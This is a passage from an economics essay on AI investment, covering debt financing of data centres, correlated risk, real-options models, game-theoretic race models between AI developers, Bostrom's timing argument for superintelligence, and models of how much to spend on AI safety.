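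By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023. The hyperscalers' bonds alone should exceed $305 billion this year, more than double last year's, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

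Debt can make a bad project attractive to its owner. Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $100 million, using $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. There is a 20% chance that the centre will be worth $300 million and an 80% chance that it will be worth $20 million. Its expected value is $76 million, so it is worth less than it costs to build. But if we ignore interest, the developer has a 20% chance of keeping $210 million after repaying the loan. Its average payoff is $42 million on a $10 million stake. The lenders get back $34 million on average for their $90 million.

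Lenders who knew the odds would refuse, because they would get only $76 million on average even if they took the whole centre in both cases. The developer therefore needs lenders who misjudge the risk or rely on somebody else's promise. When a hyperscaler has signed a long lease for the centre, lenders can rely on its rent, and the company that asked for the capacity bears much of the cost. The condition is most likely to fail where a thinly funded developer has no such tenant, or where the tenant is also short of money.

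Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that investors struggle to know where the risk lies, which can make a sell-off worse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but adds that the UK financial system has been resilient and that recent market swings have spread little.

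Finance experts disagree about how much the lending between suppliers and customers matters. In the Chicago Booth Review survey, Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that chip makers who lend to their customers keep more of the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke pointed out that Nvidia's loans are small compared with its cash flow, unlike the loans telecoms suppliers made to their customers in 1999. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought the arrangement makes the system more fragile.

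Parker is right about a loan that a chip maker funds itself. But the largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities, so a lot of the risk has already left the industry. That total includes safe loans to profitable companies, though, and doesn't measure how much banks would lose.

### Bets that fail together

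Diversifying across AI companies protects an investor less than diversifying across drugs, because AI companies share more of their risks. They buy similar chips, sell to many of the same customers and depend on the same investors staying enthusiastic.

AI companies also rely on similar methods. Cahn (2025), in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, objected that they were putting more and more resources into one approach, scaling up language models and refining them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He thought this would be a mistake if AGI needed a scientific breakthrough. He also believed that progress had slowed, but METR has since found much faster improvement at Anthropic. His point about concentration still holds, because even a method that works very well can expose everyone who uses it to the same surprise.

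The benefit of spreading money over n projects depends on their correlation, a number that is 0 when results are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. If every project has the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average result is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

The next table gives the risk that remains, as a share of the risk of a single project.

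| Correlation | 30 projects | Any number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | Falls towards 0 |
| 0.2 | 48% | Never below 45% |
| 0.5 | 72% | Never below 71% |

If the correlation between projects is 0.5, an investor who owns 30 of them has hardly reduced her risk, and buying 300 more would barely help. Nobody has a reliable figure for the correlation between AI investments, partly because the industry has not been through a long downturn. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value and later regained part of it. That is some evidence that prices move together, but a market price can fall without any project failing.

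Diversification reduces the risk of backing the wrong company. The investor with a 1% chance of collecting had put all her money into one company, which had a 10% chance of winning. If she splits it equally among ten such companies, one of which is sure to win if the technology arrives, her chance of collecting rises to 10%, but she collects a tenth as much per dollar invested, so her expected gain is the same. Owning more companies can't raise her chance above 10%, because none of them pays off if the technology doesn't arrive or the winner can't keep the value.

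The right to stop investing is also worth less when AI companies' fortunes are correlated. A company that closes a data centre in a good year can sell its chips to a competitor. If demand for AI disappoints everywhere, its competitors will be selling chips too, so its own will sell for less.

### Revenue and other uses for the computers

Defenders of the spending can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a large part of the money funds an ordinary business with paying customers. The value of the option matters less for firms that depend less on AGI to make a profit.

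Cahn accepted that AI was already useful and growing fast, but argued that only AGI could justify the build-out that companies were then proposing for the next decade, with data centres drawing 100 or even 250 gigawatts. His essay doesn't calculate the revenue this would require. One reader replied that even modest productivity gains across the world economy would be worth trillions of dollars a year. But competition could pass most of those gains to customers.

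Success also makes early payment less risky. If the first trial in the drug example had succeeded before the company had to pay its 152, the project would be worth about 197 instead of 22.3, even with the same front-loaded payment. AI developers can reasonably claim to have passed several tests of this kind, since their systems have improved faster than most forecasters expected. The remaining uncertainty is mostly commercial, and faster technical progress resolves only part of it.

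Zuckerberg also says Meta can use spare computers elsewhere, which is in effect a claim about resale value. Suppose the company in the front-loaded example can recover part of its 152 whenever the first or second trial fails.

| Share of the 152 recovered | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| None | 22.3 |
| 10% | 35.2 |
| 50% | 86.9 |
| 85% | About 132 |

The company would have to recover about 85% to be as well off as if it had paid in stages. Meta might come fairly close on some of its equipment, because it can use computers to choose advertisements and rank posts. A lab that only trains and sells AI models has fewer alternatives. Even Meta would get less value from the last spare computers than from the first, because it would fill the best uses first.

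### The investor and the company

A diversified investor who buys shares holds something more like the front-loaded project than an option, because she pays the full price at the start. She has limited liability and can sell whenever the market is open, but bad news lowers the share price before she can sell, so selling protects her only from further losses. She can, however, limit the shares to a small part of her savings.

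A small venture stake can be a true option if it comes with the right to invest more later on fixed terms. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for a stake and the right to invest another $100 million. There is a 20% chance that the lab does well, in which case the second investment would be worth $300 million. Otherwise both investments are worthless. The fund would make the second investment only if the lab did well, so the deal is worth 0.2 × (300 − 100) − 20, or $20 million, ignoring the value of the first stake. A fund that had to commit all $120 million at the start would lose $60 million on average.

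The fixed terms are essential. Many investors have only the right to join the next round at the company's price at that time. If the lab has done well, that price will already be high, so the right is worth much less than a right to invest on fixed terms. The Swiss start-up's investors would be better protected, because they agree on the whole round in advance and hold back most of the money.

Investors can also negotiate better protection than common shareholders have. Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, whose holders are paid before common shareholders if the company is sold. Kurz and colleagues cite research by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, who found that the headline valuations of private companies average about 48% above the fair value of their common shares. An employee's common shares in an AI lab may therefore be worth much less than the lab's headline valuation implies.

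The fund managers' incentives are a weak point. *Frontier AI Labs* explains that large funds like these companies because they can invest billions in them, collecting tens of millions of dollars a year in management fees and potentially billions more from their share of the profits. Managers who share in the gains but bear little of the losses have a free option on their clients' money and, like any option holder, gain from a wider spread of outcomes.

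A company that builds data centres can't limit its exposure to a small part of its savings or negotiate to be paid first. Losing the $200 billion that Zuckerberg was willing to misspend would take several years of Meta's profit, whereas the owner of a $20 trillion portfolio of shares would lose 1% and could recover it in an ordinary month. Meta would probably survive, but a smaller company with the same strategy and more debt might not.

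### What option models advise

Two papers from 2026 apply option theory to AI directly. Kurz and colleagues value the Swiss start-up by listing four milestones over two years, with a probability, a value and a discount rate for each. The chances of reaching them fall from 82% to 38%, and the discounted values add up to 110 million francs. They then subtract the 15 million to be raised and add 5 million for the team and its ideas, which gives a valuation of 100 million.

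The method makes it easy to see which guessed probability affects the firm's value most. The last milestone, when the firm would have at least ten customers and its own model in use, contributes 44.6 million. Lowering its probability by ten percentage points removes 11.7 million, about nine times as much as the same change to the first milestone. If all four probabilities were ten points lower, the firm would be worth about 77.5 million.

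The calculation doesn't show that the guesses are right. Its total exactly matches the firm's asking price, and its inputs came from the firm's own plans. Kurz and colleagues present the case as a demonstration and leave testing to later work. They also subtract the whole 15 million, although the investors would pay 13.5 million of it only if the second milestone was reached. Using their 67% chance for that milestone, the expected payment is about 10.5 million. Subtracting the full amount lowers the total, but the sum may also be too high because it may count some gains twice. Each milestone's value includes the opportunities it opens up, and the sum then adds later milestones as well.

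In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) studies a firm deciding when to install AI. The firm can deploy a full system now, run a small pilot, or wait a period to see how good AI becomes. Deploying earns money immediately, but the installed system captures only part of later improvements. A pilot earns nothing, but it teaches the firm how to use AI well, and the firm can still decide not to go further.

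In Tewari's illustration, today's AI has a capability of 1, and the firm's full system costs 2. The table shows the value of each choice.

| Expected capability next period | Share of the improvement an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

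When the expected capability is 1.8, the firm should deploy now if its system would capture at least 48% of the improvement. When the expected capability is 2.4, that threshold rises to 73%. Faster progress makes AI more valuable to the firm but can also be a reason to delay a full commitment. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, says these illustrative numbers are not estimates of real returns.

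A data centre with a good power connection will benefit from much of the next improvement in chips, since the owner can replace the old ones. The chips benefit from better software but can't be upgraded to the next generation of hardware. On this reasoning, a company that expects very rapid progress should secure sites and power quickly but buy chips more slowly.

The model also implies a problem for the builders' revenue. If their customers follow Tewari's advice, many will run cheap pilots and postpone the large purchases that the data centres need. The customers would then keep the option to wait, while the companies serving them would have already signed the leases. Tewari largely leaves out competition, except as a fixed cost of delay, so the model can't show how cautious customers would remain if a rival were about to move first.

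## Whether waiting keeps its value when rivals race and errors are permanent

A firm can safely follow Tewari's advice and run a pilot only if no rival takes the market in the meantime, and AI developers can't count on that. Under option theory, a firm should put off an irreversible step while the outcome is very uncertain. Few outcomes are more uncertain than AGI, yet companies and governments are speeding up. Economists usually explain this by preemption, which means acting early because a rival who acts first would take the prize.

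### Rivals who hold back

Rivalry doesn't always cause a rush. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two firms competing for a patent may both wait, and may wait longer than a single firm would.

Suppose a research project costs $120 million and leads to a patent worth $300 million today. Next year the patent will be worth either $500 million or $100 million, with equal probability. If two firms do the research, each has an even chance of getting the patent. A firm that sees its rival start will start at once, since it would otherwise lose the patent. The table gives the value to each firm in millions of dollars, at a discount rate of 10%.

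| | Start today | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| A firm with no rival | 180 | 173 |
| Each of two equal rivals | 30 | 59 |

A firm with no rival should start today. Two rivals should both wait, because if one starts, the other will follow, and each will have only half a chance at the patent. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Weeds's comparison of such rivals to marathon runners who keep pace with one another and put off the sprint.

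Both firms wait only because a head start is worth so little. If the first firm to start were sure of getting the patent, starting alone today would be worth 180, compared with 59 for waiting. Both firms would then start today, and each would end up with 30.

In Weeds's model the patent's value drifts up and down. Wim Naudé and Thomas Gries, in a 2022 paper on investment in AGI, also allow for sudden jumps. A breakthrough can sharply raise the value of the research, and a backlash such as a public revolt against AI can destroy much of it.

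The risk of a sudden change can weaken the case for waiting. Under McDonald and Siegel's rule, a firm facing a 4% interest rate and 20% volatility should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Suppose there is also a 10% risk each year that a new law closes the field to anyone who hasn't yet invested. In the formula, that risk adds to the interest rate, so the firm should invest once the project is worth about 1.5 times its cost. But if the law would shut down existing projects too, investing early gives no protection. Naudé and Gries study a single investor, as Tan points out, so nobody in their model can lose the prize to a rival.

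### A shared catastrophe

Weeds's firms can lose only their research money. Tan asks what happens when a failure by one player ruins both.

Two players, which could be countries or companies, are able to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of a safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the probability that it is safe. The follower gets a share S of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. The payoffs are

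Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D, the expected cost of the catastrophe, appears in both lines. A player deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two, so the term cancels. Leading is better than following when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D has dropped out. To find out whether deployment is worth doing at all, the player has to compare the leader's payoff with zero. It is positive only when

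V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose deployment has a 0.8 chance of being safe and costs $1 trillion, a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. A company will race once the prize passes 1/0.8, or $1.25 trillion. But deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 21/0.8, or $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The next table shows the payoffs for a prize of $10 trillion, which falls inside it, and the effect of a catastrophe ten times worse.

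| What happens | Payoff if D = 100 | Payoff if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The company deploys first | −13 | −193 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −200 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is better than following by 7 in both columns. So the larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race, even though it raises the prize needed to justify deployment from 26.25 to 251.25.

Tan also assumes that the chance of safety rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If eight years of research bring the chance to 0.8, eight more would bring it to 0.96. Deploying for the same prize of 10 would then be worth 4.6 to the company instead of −13. Both players would be better off if they both waited, but each has a reason not to.

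Tan's model has a gap because it compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment. He lets V move at random, as standard option models do, but neither threshold uses that movement. He shows why a racing company ignores the size of the catastrophe, but he leaves it to later work to calculate the value of the option to wait, which the company gives up by refusing to wait.

### Tan's remedies

Tan expects voluntary pauses to leave the payoffs unchanged, so he wants to change them. His first remedy is private liability, under which a company would post collateral before deploying and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader pays this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the collateral must be 2D, or $200 trillion in the example, to make a company as cautious as someone who counts both players' losses. He concedes that nobody could post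 that much, but argues that a smaller sum would still help.

The required collateral may be smaller than he thinks. In his equation, the company loses the collateral only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time, but in his description it loses the collateral whenever it deploys without a certificate. A certain loss of $40 trillion would have the same effect as the $200 trillion in his equation, though that is still far more than any company could provide.

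The second remedy is to share the gains. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any enormous profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examined such promises in an earlier race model, in which firms cut safety to finish first. In Tan's model, the follower's share must be very large to make much difference.

| Follower's share of the prize | The company races once the prize passes |
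|---|---|
| 0% | $1.25 trillion |
| 20% | $2.1 trillion |
| 40% | $6.3 trillion |
| 45% | $12.5 trillion |
| 48.8% | $51 trillion |
| 50% | It never races |

Promising a rival a fifth of the profits would barely slow anyone down. Sharing profits slows companies only when the winner and the loser end up almost equal, and a company that expected that might hesitate to invest.

Tan's third remedy is verification, meaning inspections and monitoring of computer chips that show each side how far the other has progressed. A company that knows its rival is years away has time to be careful. But a lagging rival would learn from the same inspections that it was about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with shared gains.

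He expects little from a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, because it would raise the players' estimates of D, which don't affect the race. This seems too pessimistic, since a disaster could also change their estimates of π, and a lower π raises the threshold for racing. At a safety chance of 0.1, the threshold would be $10 trillion instead of $1.25 trillion.

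### If the rival might wait

The catastrophe cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q when the company waits, and that otherwise nobody does. With nothing for the second mover, the company should deploy when

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

| Chance that the rival deploys if the company waits | The company deploys once the prize passes |
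|---|---|
| 100% | $1.25 trillion |
| 90% | $3.75 trillion |
| 50% | $13.75 trillion |
| 0% | $26.25 trillion |

Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back triples the threshold. With a prize of $10 trillion, the company should wait as long as it puts the chance of its rival deploying below 65%. If both companies are that confident in each other, neither has a reason to deploy, even without a treaty. If both lose confidence, each should rush. The same payoffs can therefore lead to a standstill or a race, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

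Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND similarly found in 2025 that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe players who haven't started racing, whereas he describes a race in which the rival speeds up by default. That is a claim about how today's companies behave, which he can't establish with his equations.

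Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, offer a more direct challenge. They model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while a safety threshold rises steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm gets further above it. When the risk is low, the firms only race. At moderate risk they may race or hold back, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer stable but holding back is.

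In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the size of the danger matters because pausing reduces it. While the leader pauses, the safety threshold catches up, and a rival who is behind must close the gap before adding to the risk. In Tan's model, by contrast, a pause only lets someone else deploy an equally dangerous system. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

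A similar split appears between countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). If the harm from a catastrophe exceeds a certain threshold, pausing is a country's best response. But when two countries are nearly level, the stable outcome tends to be a race.

Tan's assumption that both players are equally safe may understate how attractive racing seems to the people involved. Suppose a company thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. If D, the loss from a catastrophe, is $100 trillion, deploying first prevents an expected loss of $10 trillion, so the company should deploy even a system with no commercial value. A difference of just over one percentage point would be enough. Both companies can believe they are the safer one, and a worse catastrophe then makes both hurry more.

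### More than two players, and an agreement

Tan argues that adding players doesn't change his result, because the shared loss cancels between any two of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding players can make the race worse, because each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power to use for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would drop from 75% to about 4%.

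The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition to fit them. The 69 months and the 4% are the model's results, and they depend on safety research being very productive, with a year of it cutting the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research achieved much less, slowing down would help much less.

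The industry has discussed such a rule. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. On 29 September the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits.

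The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to reduce the danger somewhat through better safety work, without slowing the race. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan's most surprising result is that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

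### How fast a planner would go

Economists often compare a race with the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. Tan's planner counts the catastrophe twice, because it hits both players, and deploys only when

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

In the example this is 41/0.8, or $51.25 trillion, about twice the level at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the company alone. The planner also faces no rivals.

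Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast such a planner should adopt a transformative technology whose dangers become clearer over time. They found in 2024 that adoption should be gradual, because some sectors may be unable to switch back after a disaster.

Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a country $5 billion next year, and a 20% chance of doing $15 billion of harm a year. Everyone will know which within a year. If the country can then switch it off, adopting now has an expected gain of $4 billion and an expected loss of $3 billion, so the country should adopt. If the harm is permanent, its present value is about $150 billion at a discount rate of 10%. The expected loss is then $30 billion, and the country should wait.

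Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage grows with its productivity. Firms that don't pay for all the damage will adopt it too quickly.

Uncertainty might lead a planner to invest less even without any danger of catastrophe. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, with a planner who decides how much to spend on computing power. In the basic version, the planner knows how much work AI will automate. In a second version, the planner is unsure, and Epoch AI explains that this uncertainty, combined with risk aversion, can reduce or delay investment.

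This is consistent with Pindyck's point that uncertainty about how difficult a project is gives no reason to wait, because every alternative that Epoch AI allows is a world in which automation stalls before it is complete. Adding uncertainty therefore also makes the planner more pessimistic. Someone who thought that AI might do better than the basic forecast could reasonably spend more. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic behaviour among AI companies, so it can't show how much of the planner's caution would remain in a race.

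### Bostrom's case for hurrying

In these models, the loss from waiting is money or the prize. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the people who die during the wait as a loss. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only the interests of people who are already alive.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If launching it today would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

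(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares this with a patient who accepts dangerous surgery because the disease is fatal anyway.

People may still have reason to delay AI until it is safer, just as a patient may wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore models the risk as falling as safety research advances, and calculates how long people should wait.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if the risk falls 50% a year |
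|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle column, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of the people waiting would die in that time and miss the longer life.

The 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's model is too high for the near future. He gets it by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, but by his own figure 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that death rate and the rest of the model unchanged, a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months. The argument for launching at a high risk then depends much more on safety research being slow.

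Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can test the real system. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and today's risk of 20% falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year after that, which makes the best pause about nine months.

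The developer would pause to learn as much as possible before the irreversible step, as a drug company does before its last trial. But the pause would come when a rival has most to gain by going first. Bostrom thinks the leading company is ahead by only a few months, so a nine-month pause could outlast its lead. Gan's main example places three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month race. He and Tan would expect companies to hurry through the period when waiting is most valuable.

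Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later ones, drive AI development to less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

### Facts, and whose lives count

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work put first, and ignores what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence.

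Critics made similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived if they had. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethical view and that its implications are worth working out. Another participant defended the premise by arguing that most people care mainly about those alive now.

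Some of this dispute is about facts. Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the risk, or whether superintelligence would extend lives by as much as Bostrom assumes. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk in his simple calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. Whether a pause would hold and whether a rival would use it to get ahead are also factual questions, and Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about both. Inspections could answer some of these questions.

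Better evidence wouldn't settle whether future people count. Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Among the 8 billion people alive now, that saves 8 million lives on average, far fewer than the 62 million people who die in a year. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, the same delay saves a billion lives on average. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if we count future people, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

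There is also a moral disagreement about whether longer lives for some people can justify the deaths of others. Bostrom notes that his x can stand for the share of people killed instead of the chance that everyone dies. Under his formula, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would then be justified, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Someone could accept a risky operation for herself and still reject that launch because she thinks one person's extra centuries don't make up for another's death.

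Agreeing on whose lives count would not by itself stop companies from racing. If two companies both valued every future life, D would be far larger for each. If each also believed its own system was slightly safer than the other's, each would have an even stronger reason to deploy first.

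## Whether spending on AI safety depends on tiny probabilities

Counting future lives also changes the case for spending on AI safety. A donor can multiply a tiny cut in extinction risk by the number of people who might ever live, an argument that critics call fanatical. She can instead count only people alive today and weigh the cost as a government does when deciding whether to make a road safer.

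### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) set out the argument from future lives in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the galaxies around ours could support 10²³ people, so that every second of delay in settling those galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to imply that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should speed up technological progress.

Bostrom instead advised anyone who accepts this view to "Minimize existential risk", meaning the risk of an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically hasten or delay settling them by only years or decades. If a settled future lasted a billion years, cutting the risk of never reaching it by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of that future.

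As Russell's example showed, numbers like these can make a minute cut in the risk look better than saving many people for certain. If a critic replies that the true effect is a million times smaller, a defender can switch to Bostrom's higher estimate, which counts simulated minds and is 10¹⁵ times larger. This reasoning is fanatical. Bostrom's example was a cut of one percentage point, which is not a tiny probability, but nobody can show that a particular donation reduces the risk by anywhere near that much.

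Bostrom also considered people who care only about those already alive or sure to be born. On their view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. He thought they should treat the risk as very important but weigh it against poverty and disease.

### Jones's formula

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

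People should pay that much only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones's formula allows for spending that works less well:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Since an average American consumes about $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. The last term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The result is

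0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

He then builds a fuller model, in which the risk falls from δ₀ as spending x rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The parameter φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arises once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

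| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. For example, with a risk of 0.1% and everything else at the baseline, optimal spending is zero.

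None of these results relies on a tiny probability or a vast future population. Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year.

### Ten years of spending

The baseline answer is hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. In conference slides, Jones states the baseline assumption more simply, as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The average American would therefore give up $85,000 to lower her chance of dying by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000, so she should refuse. Yet the model implies she should pay 15.8% of GDP for ten years, a total of about $134,000.

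The mismatch seems to come from how the model counts time. It includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but weighs only one year's cost against the value of a life, which it measures in years of consumption. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. If the model included all ten years of costs, optimal spending would be zero in the baseline and in most of the 10 million runs.

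The simple formula needs the same correction but still supports spending a large sum. Valuing 340 million Americans at $10 million each, then multiplying that by 1% and by 0.01, gives $340 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year instead of 1.8% of income every year.

The full model also supports heavy spending if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spending a year's GDP would cut a 5% risk to 3.75%, a reduction worth $125,000 to a person whose share of the spending is $85,000. So spending a large share of GDP is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or the money reduces risk more effectively than Jones's baseline assumes.

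### How much safety a dollar buys

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the boldness of Jones's paper but questioned the 0.01 figure. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI. If a proposal works by slowing AI, its cost includes the delay in AI's benefits, which Jones's model leaves out.

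Lashkari also says the survey may be biased. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who complained that many of the survey's questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Moderate bias wouldn't change Jones's results, because his 1% is already a fifth of the survey's lower median. But it would matter a great deal to the corrected version, which needs the higher figures.

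Joshua Gans, another economist, goes further in *I think we will be ok*. He writes that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, η is close to zero and little safety spending is worthwhile. But he gives no evidence that research into safer systems would fail.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that a planner who thinks the chance of doom is around 1% would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They compare a world with risky AI to one where a good outcome is certain, so their 10% is the most that people should pay for complete safety. It does not show whether anyone can provide that safety.

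### A government's cost-benefit test

The most careful argument for safety spending that doesn't rely on the far future covers more than AI. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley examine whether a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters passes the test that US agencies apply to other safety rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use published estimates to put an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

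They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
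4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

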